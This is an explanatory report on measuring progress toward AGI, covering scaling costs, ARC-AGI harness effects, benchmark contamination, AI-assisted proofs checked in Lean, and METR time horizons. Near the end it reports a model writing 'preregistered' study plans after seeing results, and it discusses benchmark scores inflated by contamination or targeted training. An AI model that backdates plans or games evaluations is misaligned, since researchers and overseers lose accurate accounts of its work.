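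Power and money also limit scaling. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking puts the largest operational AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Tom's Hardware reported that, after their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% on the year before. If spending kept growing at that rate and nothing else improved, a hundredfold increase would take about eight years. Better chips and algorithms shorten that time, but it would take longer if investors lost patience.

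### Reading a curve beyond its last point

To plan a model at this scale, a developer trains a series of small models, fits a formula to the results, and extrapolates to a model that may cost a thousand times more. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a scaling law a local empirical model, not a universal theorem, because different ranges can have different slopes. Hoffmann's team saw this curvature in their own data, where the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their results led to different predictions. They left it for future work.

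*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested whether the Chinchilla formula could predict the results of larger runs from smaller ones. The formula fit the full dataset well, but when it was fitted only to small runs, its predictions for larger runs became less accurate as the gap in compute widened.

Even without curvature, the data may not determine the forecast. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for different sets of constants that fit the same measurements almost equally well. On artificial data, they found two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the best possible. When extended to 300 times the largest training run, the curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in their predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss.

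They then took four real series of models from the literature, including Llama 3, and looked for curves that fitted at least as well as the one the standard method returned. Those curves disagreed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread comes from poor fitting rather than real ambiguity, since the standard method's fitting errors were 2% to 180% above the minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei offer a slower method that repeatedly divides the possible constants into regions and discards every region that cannot contain a nearly optimal fit. It gives a guaranteed range of predictions if the formula itself is right.

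The factors are so large because loss falls slowly as compute increases. With Hoffmann's published exponents, lowering the avoidable loss by another 10% takes about twice the compute, so two forecasts can predict nearly the same loss but very different compute requirements. This matters less to someone with a fixed compute budget who only wants a rough estimate of the loss.

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not show what the model could do, because nobody has a formula that converts loss into the ability to finish a month-long project or learn a new job. Pachocki named the abilities that appeared at losses of 0.91 and 0.76 only after OpenAI had built the models, and he says it was not at all clear beforehand that they would appear there. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. If AGI needs an ability that no current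 model has even in part, a smooth curve through current models cannot show whether, or at what loss, that ability will appear.

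## Benchmarks made of unfamiliar problems

Giving a model unpublished problems is one way to test whether it can learn something new. François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills, released such a test in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Harder versions followed in March 2025 and March 2026. Models have since come close to full marks on all three, and did so on the newest within six months of its release.

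### Grids, then games

An ARC-AGI-1 task shows a handful of example pairs, each with an input grid and an output grid of coloured cells. The solver has to find the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input and get every cell right. In an invented task, every input has several grey rectangles on a black background. In the output, the largest rectangle is red, the smallest is blue and the others stay grey. In the first pair, the largest rectangle is also the leftmost, so "colour the leftmost one red" would also work, but the second pair rules that out.

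The tasks require no language or factual knowledge. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, they rely only on ideas such as the persistence of objects and basic geometry. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task, which has the same format but requires several steps of reasoning.

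ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and either presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level is easy enough that random play sometimes succeeds, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned so far.

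### Hidden tests and human players

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the foundation uses to test commercial models, and 55 private ones for a competition, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper that tests an AI agent on the public games. The semi-private games are less secure than the private ones because testing a commercial model means sending the games to its developer's servers, while competition entries run offline.

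Hiding the test does not help much if the hidden tasks closely resemble public ones. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers and a prompt that did not mention ARC or its colours, but the model's chain of thought called 3 green and 6 magenta, as in the benchmark's colour code. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers therefore tried to make the games different from existing video games and from one another.

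The human comparison has also become more careful. For ARC-AGI-1, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the scores of just two people, 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. It gives a model the following score for each level it completes:

(human actions / model's actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer doesn't lower the score. Later levels count more. If each level's weight is its number, the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. A model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%. If it used twice as many actions on those levels, it would score only 7%. A total score of 7% therefore doesn't mean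 that a model solved 7% of the games.

The baseline has changed. At launch it was the second-best result among ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described it as the median among the people who completed a level. A slow model's score depends on the square of the baseline, so raising a baseline from 10 actions to 14 almost doubles the score. This may be why Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% at launch to 0.50% in the foundation's April revision.

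ARC Prize also says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that people solved every game, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48%. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but the estimate is plausible because slow players lose points quickly and those who give up miss the levels with the most weight.

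### Seven years of scores

The winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, scored about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights during the test, raised the best competition score to 53.5%.

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced a much higher score for a preview of o3, OpenAI's successor to o1. The preview scored about 75% at $200 a task and 88% at more than $1,000 a task, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post. Eleven months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 75%, for about 49 cents a task, a 400-fold drop in price.

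Larger pretraining runs alone did not produce this jump. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that, as of March 2026, the latest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they could not reason before answering.

The later tests went as follows:

| Date | Test | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best models of the time | about 3% | not given here |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 24% | $0.20 a task |
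| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 a task |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Harness built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 a task |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | not given here |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | not given here |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | not given here |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not given here |
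| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not given here |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | $26,098 for the whole test |

The late-2025 results come from ARC Prize, and the 95.0% is OpenAI's own figure. All ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table are for the semi-private games and used ARC Prize's standard harness.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, about twenty times its predecessor's score. The newsletter writer Alberto extended the trend in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and guessed that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. The guess seemed bold in July but turned out to be too cautious.

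### One model, two scores

On the same semi-private games, Astra also scored 99.9%. The difference came from what the harness let it remember.

OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol was doing surprisingly badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. OpenAI changed one setting to keep the reasoning from turn to turn, and another, called compaction, to summarise old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about one-sixth as many output tokens.

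Later headlines saying that Sol had beaten Opus 5 compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private games, where Sol had originally scored lower.

ARC Prize now reports two kinds of result. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the company built for its own model. These are some of Astra's results on the semi-private games:

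| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" still scored 34 points higher than the standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

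TNW's headline goes too far, though. The adapter holds no information about the games and only stops the model from forgetting what it has worked out. Human players remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so testing with the adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with people. The standard harness tests a narrower but still useful ability, deciding what will be needed later and writing it down. The standard harness is also better for comparing companies.

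A harness can also contain the answer. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness that people had written for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

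### What Astra did, and why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

Its notes suggest how it managed this. Astra described each game in its own shorthand, recording where things were, which rules it had found and what it planned to do. For example, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" meant that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. In a separate harness that let it run code, Astra wrote a program to solve the maze game, then added one for combat and another for the patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened on the screen. A written note may not reflect how the model chose its next move, but a program that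 correctly predicts the game is good evidence that the model has worked out the rules.

The human baseline probably understates how efficient people can be. ARC Prize paid participants for their time plus $5 for each game they completed, so they had little reason to save moves. Astra was also more expensive, at about $340 a game for its 99.9% run, compared with less than $18 for a person who finished one.

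ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said a perfect score would not prove that a system had this ability, and it held to that position after Astra. The benchmark's games are small and deterministic, and each has a fixed goal. A new job may have no clear goal, involve actions that can't be undone, and have rules that change halfway through. Both of Astra's scores come from the same games, so neither measures how it would handle those conditions.

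### Results since September

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. It scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize confirmed the result, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The article does not specify the harness, so the score is not comparable with 62.7%. If OpenAI used the adapter, the score improved by 0.1 percentage points.

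Users complained that the new model stopped during long tasks to ask strange questions and repeated steps in loops. It scored 53 on a coding index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as its predecessor. In *AI #197*, thezvi judged it more intelligent but less useful in many ways. The ARC score could not have shown either change, because the previous model had already scored close to the maximum.

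Small systems still score far below the maximum on the private competition games. Entries must run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports an official score of 16.53% under those conditions. Learning new games is therefore still difficult with little computing power, even though companies with large data centres can now do it.

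### Harder mathematics, with some wrong answers

FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, tests advanced mathematics with original problems whose answers can be checked automatically. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to early research, and Tier 4 is the hardest. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026), citing OpenAI's results, reports that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Astra later solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

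The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected edition after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems. The corrections cannot explain most of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been unusable, 29 sound ones would have remained. The best model at launch solved only two or three problems in total, so its score on those 29 would have been at most about 10%.

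OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems and solutions. Epoch did not disclose this until around the time that OpenAI announced a record score for o3 in December 2024. According to Epoch, OpenAI agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch also withholds some solutions so that it can check whether OpenAI's models do worse on those problems. A model that scores near 100% must have solved nearly all of those problems too, if the corrected set still includes them, so leaked solutions could explain only part of its score. OpenAI's own report of a score still needs more checking than an outsider's would, because OpenAI paid for the test.

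Astra scored much lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of difficult questions written by experts in many academic fields. AGI Society lists its score as 57.2% with tools. Many of the questions require specialised knowledge as well as reasoning, and a model with web access may be able to look up some of that knowledge. So the score does not show how much of the remaining 43% is due to missing knowledge, poor reasoning or errors in the exam.

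### When the checks fail

SWE-bench Verified shows how a respected benchmark can go wrong. It has 500 real programming problems from public projects, and to solve each one a model has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. It is called "Verified" because programmers screened the problems for OpenAI. For some time, companies treated the score as the main measure of coding ability.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it was no longer a good measure of coding ability. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, the tests rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark. A test might require a function name that was missing from the problem description. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in the training data of leading models.

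These two faults make each other worse. A model that remembered the original fix could pass problems with faulty tests that a good programmer seeing them for the first time would fail. Above roughly 84%, a higher score might therefore reflect better memory rather than better programming. The screening had missed the faulty tests, and public problems from well-known projects were always likely to end up in training data. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

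Auditors can look for contamination by giving a model the start of a problem and seeing whether it reproduces the rest, or by comparing its scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff. To find invalid problems, experts have to solve the ones that strong models fail and check the answer key. Checking only failures misses problems that a model passes for the wrong reason.

Models should be compared on the same items under the same conditions. OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, but Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The leaderboard had excluded from Fable's score nine tasks on which a fallback model had replaced it. Those tasks make up 7% of the test and Astra led by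 only 5.5 points, so excluding them could matter.

Someone other than the developer should also run the test and publish the cost. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each score against the cost per task, which makes it harder to present the result of an expensive run as an ordinary product's performance. Without scores from people tested under stated conditions, readers can't tell whether even a valid score of 60% is far below or well above an ordinary person's.

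### General ability or practice?

Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 may have risen because the model became better at learning unfamiliar things in general, or because OpenAI trained it heavily on similar puzzle games. OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's training to tell which.

The best evidence for targeted training concerns a different model, Opus 5. Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 scored about twenty times as high as Opus 4.8 on that benchmark. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, it improved far less and only tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training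 on data specific to the genre, while ARC Prize credits better logical reasoning. Ning's explanation seems more likely for at least part of the gain, because a model that can state the rules before trying anything was probably trained on similar games.

On the other side, OpenAI cites a player who used GPT-5.6 Sol to beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after the model's training data ended. This is only modest evidence, because it is a single success in the sequel to a well-known game. Astra's improvement in mathematics is more persuasive, because practice at puzzle games would probably not help much with research-level problems. But OpenAI could have trained heavily in both areas.

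Astra could not have memorised the hidden games, even if it had practised on thousands of others. It had to work out the rules of each one, and it did so in fewer actions than most people. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs can only repeat patterns from training. By Chollet's standard, though, extensive practice would make the result less impressive.

Scores on the day a new kind of test comes out are more informative because developers have had no chance to prepare. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 but got only 0.37% on the new games in ARC-AGI-3 when it came out. The standard harness and the squared penalty probably exaggerated the severity of this apparent failure to transfer. Rerunning the March 2026 models with their reasoning preserved would show how much of the later improvement came from better memory settings.

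A developer could test the two explanations more directly by training two copies of one base model in the same way, except that only one practises on puzzle games. If both copies did about equally well on hidden games, general ability would be the better explanation. If the copy without practice scored only a few per cent, most of the gain would have come from the practice. Outsiders can run a weaker version by keeping several unrelated collections of games private and checking whether a new model's scores rise by similar amounts on all of them.

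## New mathematics and long tasks

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of reasoning because a model's training data cannot contain their solutions, as long as the problems really are unsolved. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on the site only meant he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, which was a useful literature search but not new mathematics.

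Thirteen months later, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in the field.

### From contest problems to open ones

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI asked former medallists to mark its own. The problems are new every year, but the people who set them know a solution and expect the best students to find one within hours.

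In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about an open problem that Erdős posed in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the maximum grows only barely faster than n. The model found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows. Smithsonian Magazine lists the result among the year's AI solutions.

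In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed. Another mathematician had suggested the problem to him. Several others independently confirmed the result, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. A counterexample is an explicit set of formulas, so checking it is much easier than finding it.

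People rarely announce failures, so a trial by Epoch AI gives a better idea of the success rate than announced successes like these. With a fixed budget, AI solved 2 of the trial's 68 Erdős problems. A system can evidently do original mathematics and still fail at most of the open problems it tries, as mathematicians also do.

In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down. The solution includes an outside force on the fluid, which most experts leave out of the equations. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this approach over several years, according to Scientific American. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University then worked on it for almost a year with Claude and OpenAI's models, and made a breakthrough on 15 August, according to Willison. OpenAI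 began its own work on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the great prize problems.

The basic strategy therefore came from people, and the rumours gave OpenAI reason to think that the problem could now be solved. Finishing the argument was still far from routine. Córdoba himself told Scientific American that he was "a little bit in shock". Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result in November.

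On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. It also announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, that day.

### The Riemann hypothesis

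There are 78,498 prime numbers up to one million. A standard formula predicts about 78,628, which is 130 too many. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture which implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit. The square root of one million is 1,000.

Riemann stated his conjecture in terms of the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

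Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. A zero with a larger real part would mean that the primes are distributed less regularly.

Anthropic had already tried the problem that summer. Claude failed to resolve it but produced a weaker result about the zeros, which Anthropic published after two of its mathematicians examined it. Alpöge says the work that led to the proof began on 6 October, the day OpenAI announced its results. He reports a breakthrough on 15 November and, a day later, a proof of the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. On 20 November he posted a four-page note and a Lean proof of 17,374,215 lines, but no conventional paper.

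The proof is based on one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude substituted a chain of transformations called theta lifts. The proof bounds one quantity from above and below. Comparing the two bounds cancels a large unknown term, and the remaining inequality limits the error in counting primes. The number of lifts is crucial because each one tightens the bound but also introduces a loss, and the losses grow faster than the gains. For primes up to X, Claude suggested about √X lifts.

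In his note, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge credits Claude with dozens of such contributions. He writes that he chose the line of attack and found the right setting for it, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

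This division of credit is based on the account of Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who published the day after the company's stock-market debut. He calls the timing horrible and denies a cynical motive. In his note, he does not say which version of Claude he used or give a procedure that an outsider could repeat. The proof is therefore excellent evidence of what a leading mathematician can do with Claude, but much weaker evidence of what Claude would do alone.

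Recall is a very poor explanation for the result. The one rival proof, a human-written draft of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Masullo, had circulated privately for months. But Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, says the draft takes a completely different approach from Claude's proof, according to the New York Times report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Claude clearly drew on a great deal of published theory, as any mathematician would, but nobody had published this argument.

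Selective reporting is also less of a worry than with the other results. A company that tries hundreds of problems can announce only those that suit its model. But long before the announcement, people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a milestone for AI, and they did not expect it to be solved soon. Five weeks before, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had said that it needed something beyond current AI and suggested 2050 as a date for solving it.

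### What a Lean check guarantees

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs written in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from Lean's axioms, the definitions and what the file has already proved. The check is the same whether a person or an LLM wrote the step, and the writer's confidence doesn't affect it. If Claude invents a false lemma, the kernel will reject any attempted proof of it.

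A file can pass this check and still not prove what its author claims. The author might define "zero" in a way that leaves out the difficult cases, or add the conclusion as an axiom. Volunteers from the Lean community and Andrew Sutherland of MIT therefore looked for several kinds of problem:

| Possible problem | What the checks found |
|---|---|
| A step is missing or invalid | All 175,187 files compiled without errors |
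| The proof assumes what it should prove | The main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms |
| The theorem is not the Riemann hypothesis | It matches the definition already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics |
| The kernel has a bug | Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof |
| The files contain code that interferes with Lean | The checkers also accepted an exported copy that cannot run any code |

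The match with Mathlib matters because other people wrote Mathlib's definition before Alpöge's proof existed. Sutherland also used the theorem to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is another way to catch a faulty definition. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one independent checker took 28 minutes and another took just over three. A third at first hit its computation limit on five files but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

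The independent checkers matter because Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another written in a different programming language. Two of the checkers have also been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 21 November, the Mathlib Initiative and the non-profit that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof. A physics student's claim that the code did not prove the hypothesis attracted a lot of attention online, but the experts' checks had held up when Singal (2026) examined the claim in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*.

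Checking a formal statement is harder when no trusted definition exists. On 23 November, Anthropic released a Lean proof that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different, which would settle a conjecture from 1979. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes Anthropic's warning that only AI readers had judged whether the formal statements matched the mathematical claims. Unless people check those statements too, the Lean kernel's approval of the proof is much weaker evidence for the mathematical claims.

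### A proof that people do not yet understand

Lean also cannot explain a proof. Alpöge said he was joking when he wrote, three days earlier, that a machine-generated draft in ordinary prose had run to more than 250,000 unreadable pages. Many outlets repeated the figure. The original files did contain a lot of unnecessary material. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 300,000 lines for readers and a compact one of about 76,000 lines, according to *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a science-news article. Both prove the same results, and the compact one passed checks by Sutherland and by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo.

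IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that Claude wrote all the code and documentation for the shorter versions, while people gave direction and suggestions. Sernau described expanding the nested definitions into one long proof, looking for simplifications across the old file boundaries, and packing it up again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Volunteers had removed only about 8% of the original by deleting unused code. They also found that the final argument itself made up just 6.6% of the original, and that most of the rest built tools it relied on, including established theory that Mathlib lacked. The original's 17 million lines are therefore a bad measure of how much new thinking the proof required.

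When Sernau's team released the compact version, no mathematician had read all of it. Rubinstein is using models from three companies to help him write a guide to the ideas in the original proof. His 22 November draft was 265 pages long and still incomplete.

Mathematicians' reactions depend on whether they are judging the result or the way Alpöge published it. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said he had never expected to see even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime, and called this result "several orders of magnitude more shocking". James Maynard, also at Oxford, thinks it could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University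 objected that mathematics is about why something is true, which the proof does not explain. Conrad called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

None of these critics identified an error in the proof. Their complaint still matters to the dispute about reasoning, because explaining an argument is part of a mathematician's work, and a proof-checking kernel cannot check an explanation. When Alpöge announced a result about six-dimensional spheres in August, the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid complained to Quanta Magazine that Claude had written the paper badly.

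The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, still listed the problem as unsolved in late November. This casts no doubt on the proof, because the prize rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement one of "historic significance".

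### How long a task models can finish

A six-week collaboration on a famous problem says little about ordinary work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures more typical performance with a time horizon. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt each one several times. It then fits the model's success rate with a logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

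The variable t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, not how long the model works. At t = h the formula gives a 50% success rate, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how steeply the success rate falls with each doubling of task length.

In late 2025, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.4, so the model would complete about a third of tasks that take a person 16 hours. An employer who can check the work and discard failures may care most about the longer horizon, but someone who has to rely on every result needs a success rate much higher than 80%.

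The 50% horizon has grown very fast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a revised set of tasks, gave 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. In the January figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time closer to four months.

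METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The strongest models complete most of even the longest tasks, so the task length at which their success rate would fall to 50% lies beyond the data. Suppose a model completes seven of ten eight-hour tasks, the longest in the set. With a β of 0.4, its estimated horizon is about 35 hours. If it completes one more, the estimate rises to 88 hours. More tasks of several days or weeks would fix this, but METR would have to pay skilled people to complete them.

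The tasks also have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring. A long horizon therefore suggests that a model can keep working towards a well-defined goal, but it doesn't show whether the model would choose a sensible goal or notice that its instructions were wrong.

### Work without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected the results in both case studies. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and newer models have since come out, but the authors who judged the results knew the questions unusually well.

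OpenAI's experience with its own research also falls between the mathematical successes and these rejections. In September 2026, it said it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), found no clear improvement during the year on tasks from OpenAI's real research. These figures measure something different from METR's, because a task can count as a success even if a person had to intervene partway through.

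Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, gives examples of this unevenness in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He asked Claude Fable 5.2 to find an unsolved question in his field and write a paper about it. The model found that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee for registering a company from $50 to $1. It also found that they fell by about the same amount when the UK raised its fee. Later records suggested that the extra companies did little business. Mollick thought the research design was clever and, on a first reading, thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students.

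Mollick also thought the paper was unpublishable. It ran to 182 pages because the model added an analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. He had asked the model to preregister the study, which means publishing its plans before looking at the results. The model kept the plans in the project folder and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. In another project, it built a website about a demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but did not notice any of them itself.

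Mollick's examples are one person's impressions, and he says he sometimes could not tell whether the model or his instructions were at fault. But they are consistent with the complaints about the mathematics papers. In both cases, the models did impressive technical work but were much worse at deciding what a reader needed.

Such work lacks two benefits of an automatic checker, which provides a reward for reinforcement learning and lets people use a model that is usually wrong. If each independent attempt at a proof has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being correct, 5,000 attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which Lean will identify. Without Lean, a mathematician would have to find the roughly five correct proofs among 5,000 plausible manuscripts.

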